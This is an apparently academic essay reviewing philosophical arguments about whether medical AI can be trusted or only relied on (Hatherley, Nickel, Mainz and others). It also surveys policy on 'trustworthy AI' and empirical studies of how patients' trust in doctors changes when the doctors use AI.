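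Hatherley objects that an automatic pencil sharpener also ought to do its job, yet nobody trusts one. But Nickel had already dealt with this kind of case in a footnote. Expecting something to work and thinking that it should isn't trust unless one also gives it discretionary authority. Giving it authority merely because there is no other good option isn't trust either. A pencil sharpener has no authority over any question. It sharpens a pencil, and the user can see whether the point is sharp. Even a sharpener that stops automatically applies a setting its maker fixed in advance, which Hart's definition excludes.

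A device that does settle questions would make a better counterexample. Nickel allows that people sometimes give discretion because the answer is arbitrary. A hospital might have one dose of a drug and two patients with equal claims to it, and use a lottery machine to choose between them. The staff expect the machine to be fair, think it ought to be, and let it decide something of great importance. This seems to meet all of Nickel's conditions, yet it would be odd to say that they trust the machine in anything like the way Brendan trusts Dr Smith.

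Nickel could accept that they trust the lottery in a thin sense, since he doesn't claim that trust in AI meets all the conditions of trust between people. Or he could require anything with discretion to take relevant factors into account. This would exclude the lottery but not medical AI, since a risk score combines many facts about a patient that a lottery ignores. However, Hart wrote of factors that we must "conscientiously weigh", and Hatherley could fairly doubt that software does anything conscientiously.

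Hatherley's other objection is that discretionary trust is a version of the reductive view, on which trusting AI is nothing more than trusting the people who design, deploy and oversee it. This overstates Nickel's commitment, because Nickel leaves the question open and sketches a reductive account only to show that one is available. Nickel also raises a difficulty for the reductive view. Good developers can produce a bad system, and vice versa, so judging the system is not the same as judging its developers. In his sketch, doctors trust the developers through the system without knowing who they are, much as someone stuck at home in quarantine may come to trust whoever delivers the parcels.

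Even if the reductive view is right, it doesn't obviously follow that the doctor "does not trust the system at all", as Hatherley in effect concludes. Trust in a hospital may consist entirely of trust in its staff and procedures, and nobody infers from this that patients don't trust hospitals. The comparison is imperfect, since staff are part of a hospital but programmers aren't part of a program. Nickel and Hatherley do agree about who can be blamed, since on both accounts only people can owe the doctor anything.

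Nickel's idea has found some support among specialists. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, which sets out an international panel's recommendations, uses a minimal definition much like his, in which trusting AI in healthcare means giving a system discretionary power over a particular task. The panel also agreed that trust leaves people vulnerable to betrayal. If betrayal requires someone to violate an obligation, this makes sense only if the people behind the system are the ones who might commit it.

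### Trustworthy without goodwill

Mainz argues that even if AI fails every account of *interpersonal* trust, it makes more sense to judge an artificial agent by accounts of trust between agents in general. He relies on a 2012 paper about trust in robots by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. On the paper's functionalist view, as Mainz summarises it, calling an artificial agent trustworthy means that people believe it will do what it is supposed and expected to do. Hatherley's thesis is dated only two months after Mainz published his reply, and its chapter on trust discusses neither Mainz nor this account.

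The pencil sharpener is a problem for Mainz's definition. It does what people suppose and expect it to do, and the definition has no requirement of discretion, like Nickel's, to exclude it. As Mainz words it, the definition also makes trustworthiness depend on what people believe, so a faulty system would be trustworthy as long as its users thought well of it. Mainz anticipates the objection that such a view reduces trust to reliability, but he takes no side because he thinks people mostly care about reliability anyway.

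In *Keep trusting!*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) describe the dilemma behind this exchange. If trust is purely a matter of knowledge and evidence, it is hard to say how a trustworthy system differs from a merely reliable one, but if trust requires goodwill, "trustworthy AI" looks like a category mistake. They defend the idea of trustworthy AI, arguing that it requires more than reliability but doesn't depend on goodwill.

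One proposal seems to face the first half of the dilemma. According to the review *Beyond the algorithm*, the philosopher Ramón Alvarado holds that AI should receive at most epistemic trust, which people give to a source purely for its capacity to provide information. This kind of trust is hard to distinguish from confidence that the source is reliable.

Ferrario answers that trustworthiness also includes safety, fairness and transparency, among other qualities. Some of these may come down to reliability. For example, a skin cancer detector that works equally well on every skin colour is simply reliable for more people. Others go beyond it. If a system read every scan correctly but also passed the scans to an insurance company without the patients' knowledge, it would be reliable, but there would be a good reason not to call it trustworthy, and this reason has nothing to do with whether the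 software means well. So Hatherley goes too far when he writes in 2020 that to call an AI trustworthy is merely to call it reliable. He can still say that these further qualities are standards people set for a product, and that a product which meets them all remains incapable of betraying anyone.

Philosophers also disagree about what justifies calling a system reliable. Ferrario cites Durán and Pozzi's *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025) for the two leading proposals. One is transparency, people's ability to inspect how the system works. The other is computational reliabilism, on which people can be justified in accepting a system's results because its methods usually produce correct ones, even if nobody can follow its workings. Either might give a doctor good grounds for relying on a system, but wouldn't make the system care about her patients.

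### Do newer systems have motives?

These critics can all accept Hatherley's premise that AI lacks motives of its own. His thesis excludes the systems most likely to be counterexamples to it, which are "strong" AI (a programmed computer that really has a mind) and artificial general intelligence (a system that can solve problems nobody designed it for). He wrote in 2023 that existing systems were limited to weak and narrow AI, but "narrow" no longer describes current systems well. As Ferrario notes, people now use applications such as ChatGPT and Claude for entertainment, creative ideas, company and mental health support, as well as for help with decisions.

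However, being able to do more kinds of task does not by itself give a system motives. A system might manage a patient's care over several weeks, booking tests and changing its plan when a result is abnormal. It would have goals, at least in the sense that knowing its aims helps to predict what it will do. But Hardin's automaton had goals in that sense too, and he would not have trusted it. To meet his condition, the system would also need an interest of its own in continuing the relationship.

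Jones's condition is harder to apply because it requires the trusted person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. A patient can tell a conversational system that she is depending on it, and this may change its answers. If being moved by a thought only means responding to it in suitable ways, such a system might meet part of the condition. If it also means caring what happens to the patient, the change in answers is weak evidence that the system is moved.

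A warm manner is even weaker evidence, because developers have reasons to make an AI seem warm. Nickel quotes Siau and Wang, who advised fellow practitioners in 2018 that presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet would help people begin to trust it.

Recent writers have not generally concluded that newer systems deserve interpersonal trust. Donati (2025), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, considers autonomous agents that take on increasingly complex tasks and decisions. She argues that we should neither dismiss trust in them altogether nor apply frameworks of "genuine" trust to them. Hanhart and Zohar (October 2026) still hold that an algorithm has no commitments and is not accountable for anything, though their main examples are systems that read retinal images. Ferrario thinks the persuasiveness of language models will give some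 philosophers more reason to model trust in AI on trust between people.

If a system turned out to care about its patients, Hatherley would have to decide whether trust requires obligations as well as motives, because such a system might still be incapable of deserving blame.

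## Whether the distinction matters for patients, doctors and policy

Mainz raises what he calls a "so what" objection, which applies even if Hatherley is right that nobody can trust medical AI. If trust differs from reliance only because the trusted party must have motives or intentions, Mainz argues, it is trivially true that AI can't be trusted, and nothing bad follows. He thinks people mostly care whether a system is accurate and performs consistently, though he adds in a footnote that they should care about bias too. He compares criticising medical AI for not being trustworthy to criticising a beloved vintage sports car for not loving its owner back, which a car can't do and can't reasonably be expected to do.

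Mainz shows that AI's lack of trustworthiness isn't a defect in AI, which is a good reply to anyone who complains about the software. But he doesn't show that patients' trust in their doctors is safe, and that is Hatherley's main worry. Hatherley thinks patients would rely on AI for things they used to trust a doctor with, and that their relationships with their doctors could suffer as a result.

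Some clinicians share his priorities. In *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, the interview study of eight obstetricians and five midwives in England, most didn't mind whether a university or a company had built the planned heart-rate system, "as long as it works and it's reliable", as one midwife put it. They wanted to know which patients the developers had tested it on and how often it was wrong. The researchers conclude that these clinicians wanted to trust *that* the output was correct, rather than trust *in* the system. However, none of them had used the system, and several thought their patients would be warier of a product made for profit.

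### Who answers for harm

In his thesis, Hatherley gives a practical reason to care about the distinction. He thinks medical AI already makes it hard to say who is responsible when a patient comes to harm. Developers, hospitals and clinicians all contribute to the result, so each can blame the others. When software monitors patients automatically, perhaps nobody has enough control over it to be responsible for what it does. Clinicians may also be tempted to use it as a "moral buffer" that distances them from their own decisions.

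Hatherley thinks talk of trusting AI adds to the confusion because it implies that the system itself could bear responsibility. Patients may then see their doctors as unaccountable and trust them less. He takes the central idea from the philosopher Mark Ryan. In *In AI We Trust* (2020), Ryan argues, as Hatherley does, that AI cannot meet the conditions of theories of trust that require feelings or responsibility. It can meet those of purely rational theories, but Ryan thinks these describe only reliance. In a passage Hatherley quotes, Ryan warns that calling AI trustworthy would "inappropriately elevate AI" while disavowing the responsibility of those who develop and use it.

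Nickel doubts that the language of trust causes much of this confusion. He thinks a better explanation is that so many people design, deploy and maintain a system. Suppose a hospital's warning system misses a deteriorating patient. The developer trained it on old records, the hospital has since changed its laboratory equipment, an engineer has postponed an update, and the doctor on duty was looking after 30 other patients. It would be hard to divide the blame among them whether or not anyone had called the system trustworthy.

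Nickel seems to be right about this. The causes of confusion that Hatherley lists would exist even if nobody spoke of trusting AI, and he offers no evidence that the word adds to them. The law probably matters more. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, cite legal scholars who found that gaps in English law seem to protect technology companies, while clinicians must answer for defects in the systems they choose to use. Avoiding the word "trust" wouldn't change that. This legal position also complicates the last step of Hatherley's argument, because if doctors carry most of the blame, patients have little reason to see doctors as unaccountable, though they might reasonably see the companies that way.

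### The "trustworthy AI" label

Hatherley considers the European Union's pursuit of trustworthy AI valuable but conceptually confused. He suggests calling the goal "reliable AI" and keeping "trust" for reciprocal relations between beings with agency.

He cites Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who was one of the 52 members of the group that wrote the EU's guidelines. In a 2019 newspaper article, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also called it a marketing narrative invented by industry. Despite his objections to the phrase, he supported the policy. He thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, and in a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre he said that Europe's basic idea was absolutely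 right. He said that ethically trustworthy technology might help Europe compete with the United States and China, and suggested combining "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" with climate protection.

Governments still use the word "trustworthy" for AI. Hatherley notes that in 2023 the UK announced £54 million for research on "trustworthy" AI. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and has applied in stages since 2025, lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes. But the Act also places legal duties on the companies that supply high-risk systems and the organisations that use them, which is further reason to doubt that calling AI trustworthy lets anyone escape responsibility.

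The label "trustworthy AI" is vague. Researchers at IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, found that most guidelines treat trust as a means of obtaining AI's benefits. The guidelines also fail to distinguish trust between people from trust in institutions or technology, and no ethical principle appears consistently in all of them. "Reliable AI" would avoid suggesting that software has motives, but in ordinary use it would leave out privacy and fairness, which many people want from medical software as well as accuracy. It might be clearer to name each quality separately and say who guarantees it.

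Kerasidou and colleagues care less about the label than about what policymakers ask of the public. They argue that asking people to trust AI means asking them to accept that technology companies are free to honour or betray that trust. People have had reasons to refuse, as they did with care.data, a scheme begun in England in 2013 that would have reused general practitioners' records for research and other purposes. The public objected to commercial involvement and loss of privacy, and the scheme was eventually withdrawn. Officials often cite it as a lesson in what happens when the public loses trust, but Kerasidou and colleagues point out that nobody had taken the objections seriously.

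They don't expect voluntary codes of ethics to help much, because a company's promise to behave well reassures only those who already trust it. They would start with reliance, secured by enforceable rules, contracts and clear liability, because a company that faces penalties has a reason to behave predictably whether or not it cares about patients. Trust might come later if the companies earned it.

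This argument is about trust in companies and public bodies, so it would still hold if Hatherley were wrong about software. But patients can't inspect a regulator's work any more than they can inspect an algorithm, so to rely on regulated AI they still need some confidence in the regulator. Nickel makes a related point, that accountability can support trust instead of replacing it. He is replying to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that we should hold the makers of AI accountable so that we don't need trust.

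The distinction seems to matter when patients refuse to rely on a system. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, discuss an algorithm that American hospitals widely used to allocate extra care, which referred Black patients considerably less often than white patients. They object to treating Black patients' distrust of such systems as a fault in the patients. They use the philosopher Katherine Hawley's definition, on which to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment but not rely on them to meet it. A patient who avoids a tool only because it makes mistakes may change her mind when it improves, but a more accurate tool does not address the complaint of a patient who avoids it because the hospital has neglected people like her. This case suggests that the difference between trust and reliance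 is useful for groups and institutions, although Hawley herself thought it unnecessary there.

### Experiments on patients' trust

Hatherley predicts that AI will weaken trust between patients and doctors, and researchers have begun to test how people react to doctors who use it. Chen and Cui (2025) recruited 1,762 American adults online in June 2024 for *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*. Participants imagined having moderate symptoms and read about Doctor M, who had average experience and expertise. The study randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read nothing about AI, and the other three read that Doctor M didn't use AI such as ChatGPT, used it moderately, or used it extensively.

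On a scale from 0 to 1, people's intention to seek help from Doctor M averaged 0.63 when he avoided AI and 0.50 when the description didn't mention it. It fell to 0.34 when he used AI moderately and 0.30 when he used it extensively. Chen and Cui compared the two groups without AI use to the two groups with it and found a standardised effect on the intention to seek help of −0.45 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to −0.40), which they describe as large. This is about one step on the five-point scale participants used. The effect on trust was −0.40 (−0.45 to −0.36) for the doctor as a professional and −0.33 (−0.37 to −0.28) for the doctor as a person. The results were similar across age, gender, education and political party.

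These figures probably overstate the effect on a patient of learning that her doctor uses AI. Half of the comparison group had read that Doctor M *avoided* AI, which made him more attractive than a doctor whose use of AI wasn't mentioned. The example of ChatGPT may also have mattered. Chen and Cui suggest that patients may question the judgement of a doctor who uses a general-purpose chatbot, and people might react differently to software built for diagnosis. The gap was also smaller among people who often used AI themselves, so it may shrink as more people do.

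In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) found much smaller effects. In January 2025 they showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Participants rated the doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI. The rating was 3.66 when the doctor used AI for administration, 3.62 for diagnosis and 3.61 for treatment, which is 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations lower. Participants also rated doctors who used AI as less competent and less empathetic.

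A doctor who uses AI for paperwork keeps her authority over diagnosis and treatment, yet participants trusted her less, and trust did not differ significantly among the three uses of AI. The result for paperwork is awkward for Hatherley, and also for Topol, who hopes that handing over such chores will give doctors more time to build trust.

A German study gives Hatherley more support. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In one version the doctor worked without AI. In another, AI highlighted features in images of the retina, and in a third it also suggested a diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. The last figure was significantly lower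 than the other two, which didn't differ significantly. The results fit Hatherley's contrast between a stethoscope and a system that names the disease.

In a second experiment with 570 people, Schaffernak and colleagues also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. If she saw it alongside the images, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. If she formed her own opinion first, the difference fell to about 0.18 points and was no longer significant. It seems that doctors can protect much of their patients' trust by visibly forming their own opinion first. But the participants were mostly students, with an average age of about 25, and older patients with eye disease might react differently. In the first experiment, the type of AI also made no significant difference to whether people would follow the doctor's advice.

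### What patients say about their own doctors

All of these experiments involved imaginary doctors. For *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, Berger, Håland and Solbjør (2025) interviewed 18 Norwegian men, aged 59 to 79, whose own diagnosis had involved AI. The men generally accepted the technology because they trusted the people using it. One said that trust in AI "really comes down to trust in the person". The men didn't need to understand the software, but they wanted a professional to explain it, check it and make the final decision.

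Many of their views are close to Hatherley's. Tobias said he could blame a doctor for a mistake, but "you would not have anybody to blame, if the machine made a mistake." They also found it easier to forgive a doctor, because everyone makes mistakes. At least in this group, AI involvement in their care did not confuse people about who was responsible.

But the men still trusted their doctors when AI was used, even though they expected it to become better than doctors at reading scans, if it wasn't already. This counts against the idea that patients will transfer their trust to whichever source is more accurate. The evidence is limited, since the men had agreed to the use of AI, had low-risk cancers and mostly spoke well of Norwegian healthcare. People with worse experiences of hospitals may have less trust to extend to the software.

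Participants in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of AI for heart disease, generally said their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI. Some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology. Those who had known their doctors for years said the relationship was part of the reason their opinion wouldn't change. Perhaps AI damages a stranger's first impression of a doctor more than it damages trust like Brendan's, built over 15 years.

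Clinicians are less optimistic. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reports that between 53% and 57% of respondents across 21 studies thought AI could harm relations between patients and physicians, for example by reducing trust. These respondents know the clinic well, but their answers are predictions and don't show whether AI has harmed those relations.

### What the surveys measure

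Philosophers and survey researchers often mean different things by trust. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.6% of about 13,500 patients said they trusted AI to provide accurate information about their diagnosis. Hatherley could accept this figure, because he would say these patients were confident in the AI's accuracy and called that confidence trust.

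The same problem affects comparisons between AI and doctors. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a 2026 study, surveyed people on how much they trusted various sources of health information. Physicians averaged 3.82 and AI chatbots 3.66. The scores are close, but they measure trust in each only as a source of information, so someone could give both a four and still feel betrayed only by the physician.

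The experiments on doctors come closer to measuring what the philosophers mean by trust. Chen and Cui asked separately about trust in the doctor as a person, and Reis and colleagues asked about empathy, which is related to goodwill. Both ratings fell when the doctor used AI, so participants weren't only worried about mistakes. But an empathy rating doesn't show whether someone thinks the doctor *ought* to help her, or would feel betrayed if the doctor didn't. Researchers could test Holton's account by describing the same diagnosis being missed by a doctor, by software and by a doctor following software, then asking participants whether they felt disappointed or betrayed, and by whom.

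Behaviour is no better as a measure of trust. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* criticises an earlier survey in which Diprose and colleagues gave physicians an imaginary case and an algorithm's estimate of the risk of a blood clot in the lung. They treated an intention to follow the algorithm's recommendation as a sign of trust. But a physician may follow a recommendation from a system she thinks untrustworthy, especially if she must decide with little other information.

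### Better machines and deferential doctors

Hatherley's forecast is about doctors who defer to AI that outperforms them. Chen and Cui did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, nor did Reis and colleagues in the advertisements they used. People may have placed less trust in doctors who used AI because they thought it would make those doctors worse at their jobs. That would produce the loss of trust that Hatherley predicts, but for nearly the opposite reason, and it might disappear once people learned that the AI was better than doctors.

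On the first condition, AI has made clear progress at reading images. Schaffernak and colleagues cite research in several specialties in which AI matched or exceeded human experts, and Berger and colleagues cite international validation studies in which it was as accurate as radiologists. But reading images is only part of diagnosis, and these comparisons don't measure how well AI chooses treatments.

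Whether doctors would defer to AI is harder to establish. Diprose and colleagues found that physicians were more likely to say they would follow the algorithm when they understood its output and could explain it to patients. But the researchers had deliberately left out clinical details that might have led the physicians to disagree with the algorithm, so the survey can't show what they would do if they did. One of the English obstetricians remarked that you couldn't tell a court the computer had said it was okay. The interviewers warn, however, that clinicians' determination to keep the final say may not last once such systems are in use. Schaffernak and colleagues also cite concerns that doctors will rely too much on AI that suggests a diagnosis, particularly if they see its answer before forming their own.

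Patients don't necessarily want their doctors to resist AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, a 2025 interview study, participants were unsure whom they would trust if a doctor and an AI reached different diagnoses. Some favoured the doctor, who knew their history, and a few would trust the AI if it worked properly. Alexander, one of the Norwegian men, imagined that a doctor declared him healthy and dismissed the AI's advice to investigate further, and that he developed cancer within a year. He said this would damage his trust in the healthcare system.
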